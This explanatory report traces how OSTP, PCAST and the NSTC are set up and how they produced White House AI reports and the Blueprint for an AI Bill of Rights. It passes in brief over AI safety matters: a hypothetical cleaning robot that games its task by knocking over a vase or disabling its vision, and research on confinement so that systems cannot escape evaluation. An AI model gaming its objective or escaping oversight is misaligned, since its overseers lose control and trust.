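# PCAST, OSTP and the NSTC: how White House advice on AI is organised

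## How the three bodies were set up, 1972 to 1993

Three bodies in and around the White House advise the US president on science and technology, and all three have worked on artificial intelligence (AI). The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is a staff office in the Executive Office of the President. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) consists mainly of people from outside government, such as professors, engineers and company heads. The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) is made up of cabinet secretaries and agency heads, and coordinates science policy across federal agencies. One official usually has a place in all three.

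Congress created OSTP by statute, and only another statute could abolish it. PCAST and the NSTC rest on executive orders, which any later president can revoke. An older law, the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972, determines whether a body has to work in public.

### FACA, 1972

Congress passed FACA to get some control over the many boards and panels through which outsiders were already advising the executive branch. The Act did not set up a science council. In its opening findings, now in the U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023), Congress called such groups a useful source of expertise but said that nobody had adequately reviewed the need for many of them. It wanted their number kept to a minimum and the public informed of their membership and cost. It also said they should be "advisory only", with the decisions left to the responsible officials.

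The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's property and purchasing agency, oversees federal advisory committees and reviews each one every year. There are about 1,000 of them, according to GSA's *Updated rule modernizes Federal Advisory Committee Management processes*.

### OSTP, 1976

Presidents had science advisers long before any statute provided for them, and could dismiss them freely. In 1973 President Nixon abolished the Kennedy-era Office of Science and Technology. The National Science Foundation took over its civilian work and the National Security Council took over its security work. Nixon also accepted the pro forma resignations of his outside science committee and named no new members. The Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research staff of Congress, describes these events as the background to President Ford's decision to rebuild the office through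 legislation instead of an executive order. Ford signed the National Science and Technology Policy, Organization, and Priorities Act on 11 May 1976.

The president nominates OSTP's director and up to four associate directors, and the Senate confirms them. Below that level, each administration arranges the office as it likes. In *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, a later Congressional Research Service report, Blevins (2023) counted six policy teams under President Biden, compared with three divisions in the first Trump administration. All the associate director posts were vacant in February 2023. Congress gave the office $7.96 million for fiscal year 2023, compared with roughly $5.5 million a year from 2014 to 2020. The National Science Foundation separately funds a research centre that supports OSTP's work.

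OSTP advises the president and helps the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) review agencies' research spending plans, but it cannot give agencies orders. According to the Congressional Research Service, OSTP and OMB set overall budget priorities together, the agencies draft their proposals and negotiate them with OMB, and the president and the OMB director make the final decisions. An OSTP director who wants an agency to change course therefore has to persuade either the agency or someone with power over its budget.

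The 1976 Act also provided for a committee of outsiders. Under the text in the U.S. Code (2010), it was to consist of the OSTP director and eight to fourteen other members, whom the president had to appoint within sixty days of the director taking office. A 1977 reorganisation plan transferred the committee's functions to the president from February 1978. The council of outsiders created twelve years later had no such basis in statute.

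### PCAST, 1990

President George H. W. Bush created PCAST on 19 January 1990 by Executive Order 12700. In a statement held by the George Bush Presidential Library, the White House promised "the best obtainable private sector advice" and named as chairman D. Allan Bromley, the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology (APST). Every later president has kept the name except Clinton, whose PCAST was a "Committee" rather than a "Council".

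Each of these presidents wrote a new charter order, the executive order that sets the council's members, chairs, tasks and end date. The White House's *President's Committee of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) Executive Order* (1993) paired the APST with a co-chair from outside government. Bush (2001), in *Executive Order 13226*, kept this pairing but let the president choose any federal official as the government co-chair. President Obama's order, the White House's *Executive Order 13539*, allowed a second outside co-chair. President Trump's 2019 order, on the White House archive site, removed the outside chairs and made the OSTP director the sole chair. President Biden restored the outside chairs in the White House's *Executive Order on President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2021). The current order, printed in the Federal Register's *President's Council of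 Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), again excludes outside chairs and has two government officials as co-chairs.

| Charter order | President | Date | Chairs | Maximum members when issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12882 | Clinton | 23 November 1993 | APST and one outside member | 16 |
| 13226 | George W. Bush | 30 September 2001 | A designated federal official and one outside member | 25 |
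| 13539 | Obama | 21 April 2010 | APST and one or two outside members | 21 |
| 13895 | Trump | 22 October 2019 | OSTP director | 17 |
| 14007 | Biden | 27 January 2021 | APST and one or two outside members | 26 |
| 14177 | Trump | 23 January 2025 | APST and the Special Advisor for AI & Crypto | 24 |

Presidents have later adjusted these ceilings. Clinton raised his to 19 within five months, and Biden raised his from 26 to 32 in *Amending Executive Order 14007* (Federal Register, 2021). Sources disagree on one date in the table, that of Order 13895. The earlier of the two Congressional Research Service reports gives 25 October 2021, when Trump was out of office, but Biden's order revoking it gives 22 October 2019.

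PCAST members are unpaid but may claim travel expenses. OSTP at first paid the council's costs. Around fiscal year 2012, when Congress cut OSTP's budget by almost a third, the Obama administration moved these costs to the Department of Energy, which has paid them ever since ($812,000 in fiscal year 2020). PCAST advises the president, and since 2010 its charter orders have also directed it to advise the NSTC on request. Its only power over agencies is to request scientific and technical information, which they must supply as far as the law permits.

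Each charter order in the table ends PCAST after two years unless the president extends it. Bush (1991), in *Executive Order 12768*, extended the first council to 30 June 1993. It expired then, and Clinton's charter order did not follow until November. A longer gap came after Obama, as Trump did not sign his charter order until 33 months into his first term. Nextgov's *Biden Doubles the Size of the President’s Science and Technology Council* (2021) describes Trump as having revived a council that had dissolved.

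A valid order doesn't guarantee a working council, because the president still has to appoint the members. Biden took eight months to do so (White House, *President Biden Announces Members of President's Council of Advisors on Science*, 2021). Trump took fourteen months to appoint his second council (White House, *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors on Science*, 2026). Presidents usually extend many advisory committees in a single order. The latest, *Continuance of Certain Federal Advisory Committees* (Federal Register, 2025), extends PCAST to 30 September 2027.

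### The NSTC, 1993

Clinton created the NSTC by Executive Order 12881 on 23 November 1993, the day he signed his PCAST order. All its members come from within government. Under the White House's *Executive Order 12881*, the president chairs the council. The other original members were the vice president, six cabinet secretaries, the heads of OMB, NASA, the National Science Foundation and the Environmental Protection Agency, and four senior White House aides, including the APST. The president may add others, and a later list on the Clinton White House site includes the secretaries of education, labor and agriculture and the director of the National Institutes of Health.

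The NSTC has more formal influence over agencies than OSTP or PCAST. All agencies, members or not, "shall coordinate science and technology policy through the Council" and share information on their research budget requests. They must also lend it staff and office support as far as practicable. But the order sets no penalty for failing to coordinate, and the council can only make recommendations to OMB on funding. The order has no expiry date, so the NSTC, unlike PCAST, does not need periodic renewal.

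Cabinet secretaries seldom do the drafting in a body like the NSTC. Clinton's order let the council work through committees, task forces and interagency groups. Blevins found that OSTP staff chair or co-chair most of these and provide administrative support. OSTP can therefore contribute a good deal to a document that carries the NSTC's name and draws on a dozen agencies, which matters for the AI reports of 2016.

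### One official in all three

The OSTP director normally connects the bodies, having also held the title of APST in most administrations. The director runs the office and, as APST, convenes the NSTC when the president so directs, presides if both the president and vice president are absent, and co-chairs PCAST. Arati Prabhakar held both posts under Biden, as did the directors under Obama, Clinton and the elder Bush. *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?* (Donovan, 2026) includes a September 2026 photograph of Michael Kratsios, identified as both Assistant to the President and OSTP director.

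The OSTP director customarily also serves as APST, but no law requires this. Congress cannot compel a president to give the director the second title. George W. Bush appointed no APST, which is probably why his PCAST order refers only to a federal "Official". Kelvin Droegemeier, director in the first Trump term, also lacked the title. Trump's 2019 order named the OSTP director as PCAST chair, and OSTP told the Congressional Research Service that Droegemeier also managed the NSTC.

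The titles differ most in what Congress can demand of their holders. The director holds an office that Congress created, needs Senate confirmation, and answers to the committees that oversee and fund OSTP. The APST needs no confirmation and gives the president confidential advice. Administrations of both parties have claimed that Congress cannot compel close presidential advisers to testify, so an APST may decline to appear. Blevins notes that congressional committees have rejected this claim, as has a court that addressed the question directly. Someone who holds both titles can testify about OSTP's programmes as director and still refuse to disclose advice given to the president as APST.

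### What FACA demands of each body

FACA applies to any committee, council, panel, task force or similar group that the president or an agency sets up or uses to obtain advice. The main exception is for groups made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal officers or employees. Groups that the Central Intelligence Agency or the Federal Reserve set up or use are also exempt.

A committee covered by the Act first needs legal authority, which for PCAST is the president's order. It must then file a charter with GSA before it may meet. This charter is separate from the order and states the committee's mission, its duties and how often it expects to meet. The membership must be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented, with safeguards against undue influence by special interests or by whoever appointed the members. Congress wrote that standard for its own bills creating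 committees and extended it to presidents only "to the extent" applicable, which leaves a president a lot of room in choosing members.

A government employee, the Designated Federal Officer, must approve each committee meeting in advance and attend it, and may adjourn it. The agency must announce the meeting in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, at least 15 calendar days ahead. The text in FindLaw's *How are advisory committee meetings announced to the public?* allows shorter notice in "exceptional circumstances" if the agency publishes its reasons.

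Meetings are open to the public unless one of ten statutory exemptions applies, such as the one protecting trade secrets. Anyone may file a written statement, but the agency's guidelines determine whether members of the public may speak, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2023). The public may inspect the committee's papers, subject to the usual exemptions for public records, and the chair must certify detailed minutes within 90 days. The committee expires after two years unless the government renews it.

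The Act also requires the president or a delegate to tell Congress, within a year of receiving a public report from a presidential advisory committee, either what action the government proposes or why it will take none.

Much of a committee's work can still happen in private. The Act covers only those subcommittees that themselves advise the president or an agency. Under GSA's regulations, a subcommittee that reports to its parent committee does not have to meet in public, as long as the full committee deliberates on the results rather than simply adopting them. Another exception, for "preparatory work", allows two or more members to meet privately to collect information, do research or draft position papers. PCAST's charter orders fit these rules closely. Since 2010 they have allowed it to form subcommittees and ad hoc groups to provide "preliminary information" to the council.

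Critics of the preparatory-work rule suspect that agencies can use it, together with email, to do a committee's real work in private. In 2011 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies government procedure, suggested a moderated web forum that would stay open for long periods and record such exchanges. The government had not adopted the idea by October 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service.

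PCAST falls under FACA because most of its members come from outside government. Clinton's order stated this, while the orders since 2010 assign the president's duties under the Act only "insofar as" it may apply. In practice, the council has still announced its meetings as a FACA committee. The NSTC is exempt because all its members are federal officials. OSTP is not covered because it is a staffed office, not an advisory committee. But if it convened a standing panel of company executives to give it collective advice, that panel would need a charter and open meetings.

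The harder cases are groups of officials who work closely with outsiders. In 2001 Vice President Dick Cheney led a group of federal officials that drew up a national energy policy. Two organisations, Judicial Watch and the Sierra Club, sued for its records, alleging that industry lobbyists had taken part so fully that they were in effect members. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against them in *In re Cheney* (2005). It held that an outsider counts as a member only if the president has given that person a vote in the committee's decisions or, if the committee acts by consensus, a veto over them. Attending meetings or influencing them is not enough. This rule is generous to the NSTC, whose committees can consult companies and universities at length and keep their exemption as long as only officials make the decisions.

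### A PCAST meeting in 2024

On 7 October 2024, late in Biden's term, the Department of Energy announced that PCAST would meet on 1 November, at the National Academy of Sciences in Washington and by livestream. The rules required 15 days' notice and the department gave 25, so it could have waited until 17 October. GSA had proposed updating its regulations in *Federal Management Regulation; Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2023), but the text current in July 2024 still had the 15-day minimum, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *How are advisory committee meetings announced to the public?*.

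The Federal Register announcement, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST)* (2024), named Melissa Edwards as Designated Federal Officer. Members of the public could send up to ten pages of written comment, which had to arrive by noon on 25 October to reach the council before the meeting. They could also register to speak for two minutes each, within a total of ten minutes. PCAST would publish all comments, and would release the meeting minutes within 45 days.

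The agenda left open whether the council would vote on any report, and listed the federal computing research programme, social science and groundwater as possible subjects. A reader of the notice could not tell which reports would come up or what was in them. The public could see the council's final deliberations and votes, after any drafting in smaller groups was over.

### Too little authority, too little influence

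People have long complained about this arrangement. The Congressional Research Service reports that some experts think the NSTC has too little authority over the agencies and PCAST too little influence on policy, and that they doubt whether anyone coordinates federal science well. Some people in the scientific community have proposed giving the OSTP director cabinet rank, and others have proposed giving the director a larger role in the budget.

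The text of the 1993 order supports the NSTC's critics, since a duty to coordinate is hard to enforce against a department that answers to its own secretary and to OMB. Biden partly met the call for higher rank by becoming the first president to put a science adviser in the cabinet, but the seat brought no new power over agencies or their budgets. The charge against PCAST is harder to assess. Congress meant advisory committees only to advise, and the president can meet the duty to respond to their reports by explaining why no action will follow. The Congressional Research Service attributes the shifting influence of all three bodies to the president, the OSTP director and the rapport between them, none of which a charter order can fix.

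## Who wrote the 2016 AI reports

The White House published three reports on AI in 2016, President Obama's last full year in office. The National Science and Technology Council issued two in October: *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), on policy, and *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), on federal research. Staff from five White House offices wrote the third, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), which the Executive Office of the President issued in December. PCAST wrote none of them, although it was active at the time and had contributed to a similar review, of big data, in 2014.

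### The workshops and the request for comment

The work became public on 3 May 2016, when the administration announced a new NSTC Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence. Its members came from twenty departments and agencies, including the Department of Labor and the Central Intelligence Agency, and from seven offices of the Executive Office of the President. Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer at OSTP, co-chaired it with Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards laboratory. Its job was to coordinate the agencies, advise on AI policy and follow developments in industry and research.

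OSTP also announced four public workshops but held five, each with outside partners. The National Economic Council, the White House office for economic policy, co-hosted two.

| Date in 2016 | Place | Subject | Co-hosts with OSTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Seattle | Law and governance | University of Washington, National Economic Council |
| 7 June | Washington | AI for social good | Association for the Advancement of AI, Computing Community Consortium |
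| 23 June | Palo Alto | Emerging topics and benefits to society | Stanford University |
| 28 June | Pittsburgh | Technology, safety and control | Carnegie Mellon University |
| 7 July | New York | Social and economic impacts | New York University, National Economic Council |

More than 2,000 people attended in person, and over 3,500 watched the livestream of the Washington workshop alone. The co-hosts also organised separate meetings and conference sessions around each workshop, and government staff attended these.

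At the Pittsburgh workshop, AI experts said that concerns about safety and control were among the main barriers to using AI. One speaker, Dario Amodei, was first author of the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which used the example of a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to finish sooner, or switch off its own vision so that it found no mess to clean. The subcommittee reprinted the paper's list of five such problems in its report. Andrew Moore, Carnegie Mellon's dean of computer science, argued that AI algorithms were too opaque for anyone to predict their failures by inspection. He recommended listing possible bad outcomes and building specialised tests for each. Participants also wanted AI developers to learn from the people who build aircraft, bridges and power plants. The subcommittee later recommended that AI and safety professionals work together towards a mature field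 of AI safety engineering.

In June, OSTP asked for written comments on the workshops' subjects. It received 161 by the 22 July deadline and published them on 6 September. Most commenters who addressed regulation opposed broad new rules for AI and wanted agencies to adapt the existing ones. The subcommittee largely agreed. It also cited comments from the AI company DeepMind and from Human Rights Watch in its discussion of autonomous weapons.

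### The policy report

The subcommittee developed the policy report, and the NSTC's Committee on Technology, which sits above it, reviewed and agreed to the text. John Holdren, the OSTP director and APST, and Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, signed the covering letter of 12 October. Several of the people closest to the work were OSTP staff, including Felten; Terah Lyons, the subcommittee's executive secretary; and Afua Bruce, the NSTC's executive director.

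The report contains 23 recommendations, 19 of them for federal bodies. The other four are for industry, schools and universities, professional societies, and public and private institutions in general. Of the 19, two are for the Department of Transportation, on sharing safety data and on rules for driverless cars and drones. Three are for the NSTC's own subcommittees, and include monitoring AI milestones and reporting on them to senior officials. One is for the Executive Office of the President to produce a follow-up report on jobs by the end of the year. The remaining 13 are for "agencies" or the government at large, on subjects such as open training data, basic research and the fairness of automated decisions about individuals.

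On long-term risk, the Committee on Technology agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. General AI here means a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. Holdren and Smith called its arrival "very unlikely" within 20 years, or by 2036. But the report cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers who replied thought human-level AI was at least 50 per cent likely by 2040. These forecasts are hard to reconcile, though the subcommittee treated all such forecasts as unreliable. It cited a review which found that past technology forecasts for more than ten years ahead were rarely more accurate than coin flips.

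The committee concluded that fears of superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". It reasoned that the government should adopt almost the same near-term policies whether or not the fears were justified. It thought the best preparation was to deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety while funding some research on longer-term ones. This reasoning holds only if the methods that make present systems safe also work on far more capable ones, and the committee did not argue that they would. It did see value in early warning, and three of the recommendations concern monitoring progress in AI at home, abroad and in industry. The subcommittee noted that monitoring would become harder if competition made commercial laboratories more secretive.

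### The research plan

On 15 June the new subcommittee directed another NSTC subcommittee, Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD), to write a research plan. Federal agencies coordinate their computing research through NITRD, which formed a task force under Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny, director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the intelligence agencies. The other members came from agencies including NASA, the National Institutes of Health, the National Security Agency and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder. Only one of them, Gregory Shannon, worked at OSTP.

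The task force set out seven strategies, which later administrations revised:

1. Make long-term investments in AI research.
2. Develop effective ways for people and AI systems to work together.
3. Understand and address the ethical, legal and social implications of AI.
4. Ensure that AI systems are safe and secure.
5. Develop shared public datasets and environments for training and testing.
6. Measure AI technologies with standards and benchmarks.
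7. Better understand the need for AI researchers.

The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan made only two recommendations. Federal agencies should work through NITRD on a framework for carrying out the plan's first six strategies, and NITRD should study the research workforce.

The task force covered the technical side of long-term risk in more depth than the policy report did. It considered systems capable of "recursive self-improvement", meaning software that substantially rewrites itself without human programmers. It called for four lines of research to keep such systems safe: self-monitoring, to check that a system still behaves as its designers intended; confinement, to stop a system from getting out while people are still evaluating it; methods by which a system could infer its users' values; and value frameworks that would provably survive the system's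 changes to itself. The task force also proposed that the government fund research towards general AI, which it too described as probably decades away.

### The economic report

The subcommittee had left the economic questions to "a separate White House working group". The team came from the Council of Economic Advisers, the Domestic Policy Council, the National Economic Council, OMB and OSTP. Holdren and Smith signed the covering letter on 20 December with Jason Furman, Cecilia Muñoz and Jeffrey Zients, who headed the first three of those offices.

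Sources disagree about who wrote *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*. An embargoed copy has the NSTC's name in its cover text, probably left over from October, and a NIST slide presentation on the website of the HPC User Forum, a supercomputing group, attributes the report to OSTP alone. The covering letter is better evidence, and it indicates that White House staff wrote the report and that the NSTC as a body had no part in it.

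*Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* also covers subjects better suited to economists than to a science council. It proposes three broad strategies: invest in AI, educate and train people for future jobs, and help workers who lose out. The third includes changes to unemployment insurance, tax and health coverage, many of which only Congress could make. The Council of Economic Advisers did much of the analysis. It estimated, for instance, that automated vehicles could threaten or substantially change 2.2 to 3.1 million existing jobs, not counting any new jobs they might create.

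The team included a short discussion of the long run, headed "The End of Work?". It described a speculative scenario in which AI replaced most human labour and society might need some way other than wages to distribute resources. Holdren and Smith signed two versions of the covering letter. The first described human-level AI within 20 years as "very unlikely" and the second as "unlikely". They gave no reason for the change.

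### Why the NSTC suited the October reports

The NSTC was suited to writing the policy report because the report describes government positions as well as making recommendations. PCAST exists to give outside advice, and could also have advised the Department of Transportation to share data, but it cannot speak for the government or commit its agencies to anything. The policy report describes the US position in international talks on autonomous weapons, including American opposition to treating remotely piloted drones as autonomous. It also describes continuing discussions between agencies on a single government policy for such weapons. Officials had to agree on such passages before publication, and the NSTC gave them a way to do so.

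The case for having agencies rather than PCAST write the report is stronger for the research plan, because PCAST could have proposed spending priorities but only the agencies could commit to following them. Federal agencies spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and the policy report lists DARPA, the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health, the Office of Naval Research and IARPA as the main funders. All but the Office of Naval Research had someone on the task force. The task force also used data that OMB had requested from every agency investing in computing research.

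To reach agreement, the task force set no research agenda for any individual agency and left each to choose priorities that fitted its mission and budget. That need for agreement is probably also why so many of the policy report's recommendations are addressed to agencies in general. The subcommittee had twenty agencies, and a demand on any one of them would have needed that agency's consent.

### The big data review and PCAST's place in 2016

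In 2014 the White House had divided a similar job between officials and outsiders. A White House working group wrote the policy report, *Big Data: Seizing Opportunities, Preserving Values*, and PCAST wrote a technical one, *Big Data and Privacy: A Technological Perspective*. Both came out in May. Officials also wrote the policy report in 2016, but nobody asked PCAST to write a technical companion. Felten's subcommittee included its own introduction to machine learning in the policy report, and the NITRD task force covered the open research problems.

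In 2016 PCAST was busy with other subjects, publishing reports on technology in cities, technology for older people and forensic science in criminal courts. It had also reviewed the NITRD programme in 2010, 2013 and 2015, but neither October report cites these reviews, even though NITRD wrote the research plan. The policy report cites PCAST twice. It cites the big data report, and it cites a 2014 letter to the president as evidence that workers trained by a digital tutor were more likely to find well-paid technical jobs. The research plan cites no PCAST document, although it does quote other outside advisers, in a 2012 National Research Council report on why computing research needs patient funding. PCAST's reviews of NITRD may still have influenced the agencies that received them.

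### Did officials want to avoid FACA?

Neither October report explains why the NSTC was chosen to write it, so any explanation is an inference. Officials may have chosen it because they needed agreement. A less flattering explanation is that they wanted to avoid the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which did not apply to the NSTC because its members were all federal officials. Holdren was well placed to make the choice because, as Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, he had a leading role in both PCAST and the NSTC.

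How OSTP ran the process counts against this explanation. It held five public events and published the comments it received, neither of which FACA required for an NSTC report. Using PCAST would also have been little burden. The council already had its charter, could have drafted in private, and had produced the big data report under the same rules.

The exemption still made a practical difference. According to the NIST presentation, the subcommittee drafted the policy report between May and September, so the writing overlapped with the workshops and continued after the request for comment had closed. The public could offer ideas and read the finished report but had no right to watch the subcommittee settle the text, whereas they would have had the right to watch PCAST's final deliberations. The subcommittee also did not have to balance its membership between outside points of view. Officials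 may well have found the exemption convenient, but the agencies' need to agree on the contents better explains the choice of the NSTC.

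## The Blueprint and PCAST's own AI work, 2018 to 2024

Between 2018 and 2021 the first Trump administration, and then Congress, made the 2016 arrangements more permanent. In May 2018 the White House set up a Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence within the NSTC, with senior research officials from the agencies as members. The committee took over the national research plan, which federal officials had first written under President Obama in 2016. The 2019 edition kept the original seven strategies and added an eighth, on partnerships between government and industry. The 2023 edition, under President Biden, added a ninth, on international collaboration.

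Congress gave this work a statutory basis with the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill. The Act put a National AI Initiative Office inside OSTP to coordinate federal AI programmes. The NSTC still exists by executive order, but Congress has also given it statutory duties to coordinate AI research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2023). A president who abolished the council would therefore have to assign those duties to another group of agencies.

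In the Act, Congress also created the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a group of outside advisers at the Department of Commerce, to advise the president and the new office. From 2021, PCAST was therefore one of two outside bodies that could advise the president on AI, and NAIAC dealt only with AI. Its members in 2024, according to NAIAC's *Harnessing AI for Scientific Progress* (2024), included James Manyika of Google, Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation. In its first report, in May 2023, NAIAC urged Biden to immediately appoint a US chief technology officer, a post in OSTP for which he had nominated nobody.

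### How OSTP made the Blueprint

OSTP, rather than PCAST or the NSTC, produced the best-known White House AI document of these years, the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. In October 2021 Eric Lander, who was both OSTP director and Assistant to the President for Science and Technology (APST), and Alondra Nelson, his deputy for science and society, called in *Wired* for an AI "bill of rights". They suggested ways to enforce it, including requiring federal contractors to use only technology that respected the new rights and passing laws to fill gaps, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022).

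OSTP then spent a year gathering views, as its *Listening to the American People* describes. It held six panel discussions with outside partners such as the Mozilla Foundation and the Center for American Progress, a think tank. A federal official moderated each panel, and the topics were consumer rights, criminal justice, equal opportunity, democratic values, social welfare and health care. Panellists on equal opportunity and on social welfare asked for ways to opt out of an automated system and reach a person instead. OSTP later made this the last of its five principles.

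The office also published a formal request for information on biometrics, meaning technology that identifies people or draws conclusions about them from their faces, voices or other physical traits. It received 130 responses. Respondents included the facial recognition company Clearview AI, the data company Palantir, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Teamsters union. About 300 people attended two public listening sessions on the request. For the Blueprint's other subjects, OSTP relied on the panels, an email address for comments, and private meetings with companies and campaign groups, which the public had no right to attend.

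OSTP published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* on 4 October 2022. More than 30 agencies and parts of agencies had worked on it, according to Nelson (2022), in *Remarks of Dr. Alondra Nelson at the White House Gathering on Technology*. It sets out five principles for AI and other automated systems:

1. **Safe and effective systems.** Developers should consult the people affected, test a system before using it and monitor it afterwards.
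2. **Algorithmic discrimination protections.** Systems should treat people equitably.
3. **Data privacy.** People should have built-in protection from abusive data practices, and a say in how others use their data.
4. **Notice and explanation.** People should know when an automated system is in use, and how and why it contributes to outcomes that affect them.
5. **Human alternatives, consideration, and fallback.** People should be able to opt out and to reach someone who can quickly fix a problem.

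OSTP added a technical companion to each principle, with examples and practical steps. Nelson illustrated the principles with an example from hiring. If screening software excluded women or Hispanic applicants, she said, the employer could find the fault in the data or the algorithm, correct it and redesign the process. She also said applicants should be able to understand that process.

### A document without legal force

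OSTP is the named author and publisher of the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). On the opening pages, it states that the white paper "is non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy". The Blueprint does not change any statute or regulation, or direct how anyone should interpret one. Neither the public nor federal agencies have to comply with it.

Daniel Chasen of the HR Policy Association, an employers' group, thought this left the document with little weight. In *White House Issues "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"* (2022), he called it a step back from what the White House had first proposed and wrote that it had neither "groundbreaking solutions nor the full-throated support of the federal government". The *Wired* article supports his view, since Lander and Nelson had raised contract conditions and new laws there, but a year later OSTP issued non-binding guidance.

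On the day of the Blueprint's launch, the administration announced agency actions on matters such as bias in health care algorithms and employers' surveillance of workers, which Nelson called "only a down payment". Arnold & Porter expected agencies to follow the Blueprint despite the disclaimer, because it showed what the administration wanted.

The reply became more convincing a year later, when Biden's main order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), directed OMB to set minimum practices for agencies whose use of AI affects people's rights or safety. OMB was to derive these, where appropriate, from the Blueprint and NIST's risk management framework. The practices included consulting the public, checking data quality, reducing discrimination, telling people that AI was in use and letting them appeal to a human. OMB issued the guidance in March 2024 as memorandum M-24-10.

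OSTP could not have imposed these practices itself. The requirement covered only the government's own use of AI, and Biden excluded national security systems from it. The Blueprint was still voluntary for companies in 2024, as it had been in 2022, including for those that screened job applicants with AI.

### The split in leadership, 2022

For about seven months of the Blueprint's preparation, OSTP and PCAST had different heads. Lander, who had led the office and co-chaired the council, resigned on 7 February 2022 after a White House inquiry into his treatment of staff. On 16 February Biden divided Lander's duties between Nelson, who took charge of OSTP, and Francis Collins, a former director of the National Institutes of Health, who became acting science adviser and acting co-chair of PCAST. The Senate confirmed Arati Prabhakar as OSTP director on 22 September, as Blevins notes, twelve days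 before the Blueprint came out.

During these months, Nelson's office finished the Blueprint under its own name, and the council under Collins had no formal part in it. This is rough evidence that OSTP's hold on AI policy did not depend on one person running both bodies. If it had, the project might have stalled or moved elsewhere when that person left.

OSTP completed a major AI document without sharing a head with PCAST, but this does not establish which body would have received the job if the split had come a year earlier. OSTP took on the project in October 2021, when Lander still led both bodies and PCAST's members had held their posts for only a few weeks. Nelson had worked on it from the start, so there was little reason to move it when she took over OSTP. The two bodies were also never fully separate, because OSTP staff provide PCAST's administrative support.

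### PCAST turns to generative AI, 2023

Before this, a subcommittee of Trump's first PCAST had looked for quick ways to advance five "industries of the future" and had chosen to concentrate on AI and quantum information science, according to slides by PCAST (2020). PCAST began a larger effort in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, when it set up a working group on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other material on request).

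Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Laura Greene, a physicist at Florida State University, led the group. The other seven members included Lisa Su, head of the chipmaker AMD, and senior figures from NVIDIA, Microsoft and Google Cloud. In the White House's *PCAST Working Group on Generative AI Invites Public Input* (2023), the group asked for submissions of up to five pages by 1 August.

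Most of the group's five questions concerned deception. It asked how people could verify that a recording was genuine, how to detect and counter AI-generated disinformation, and how to stop machine-written messages to elected representatives from drowning out real ones. The group planned to consult experts throughout the year and make recommendations to the president.

The consultation began with a public PCAST meeting, held in San Diego and online on 19 May 2023. The minutes, *Public Meeting of the President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2023), describe two panels, the first on AI in science. Anima Anandkumar of the California Institute of Technology and NVIDIA described a weather model that ran about 45,000 times faster than existing ones. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind described AlphaFold, which had predicted the structures of some 200 million proteins.

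The second panel was about AI's effects on society, and the speakers were more worried. The economist Daron Acemoglu feared that AI would widen inequality by automating work without creating new tasks for the workers it displaced. He thought it would take "a significant regulatory shock" to change the industry's direction. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, had used an early language model to write advocacy letters to members of Congress and 7,200 state legislators. Few replied, but in other experiments she found that most people could not tell AI-generated text from human writing.

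PCAST members also briefed Biden on AI in September 2023 (photograph in McKenzie, 2024, *PCAST Backs Use of AI to Accelerate Scientific Research*). A month later, he gave the council a much narrower job than the one it had begun.

### The request in Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 5.2(h) gave PCAST 180 days to submit and publish a report on how AI, and recent advances in it, could help researchers work on major social and global problems. The report had to discuss what might hinder the use of AI in research and what practices were needed to use it responsibly.

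Most of the order's other tasks went to officials, including the disinformation questions that the working group had put to the public in May. The Department of Commerce was to write guidance on detecting AI-generated content and proving where content came from, and OMB was to tell agencies how to label and authenticate their own content. PCAST's *Supercharging Research* (2024) left national security, labour markets, education, criminal justice and the authenticity of images and video to the other reports and actions that Biden had ordered.

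The council could have gone further on its own initiative, since its charter order let it advise on almost any question of science policy. But Biden had already assigned most of the work, with deadlines, to people with the authority to carry it out. A PCAST report on deepfakes would have competed with guidance that the Department of Commerce had been ordered to write.

### What PCAST recommended

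*Supercharging Research* describes how AI was changing seven areas of science, from the design of materials and computer chips to the study of human behaviour. PCAST made five recommendations:

1. **Share basic AI resources widely.** The government should expand and fully fund the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computing power, data and models for researchers. At the time it was a small pilot project that ran partly on donations.
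2. **Open federal data to approved researchers.** Agencies should provide secure access and enforce their rules on sharing data from the research they fund. Those rules should extend to AI models trained on such data.
3. **Support research across sectors.** Funding agencies may need to become more flexible about working with industry.
4. **Require responsible use.** Agencies should consider asking researchers for a plan covering the risks of AI in their projects, and should supply model procedures to limit the paperwork.
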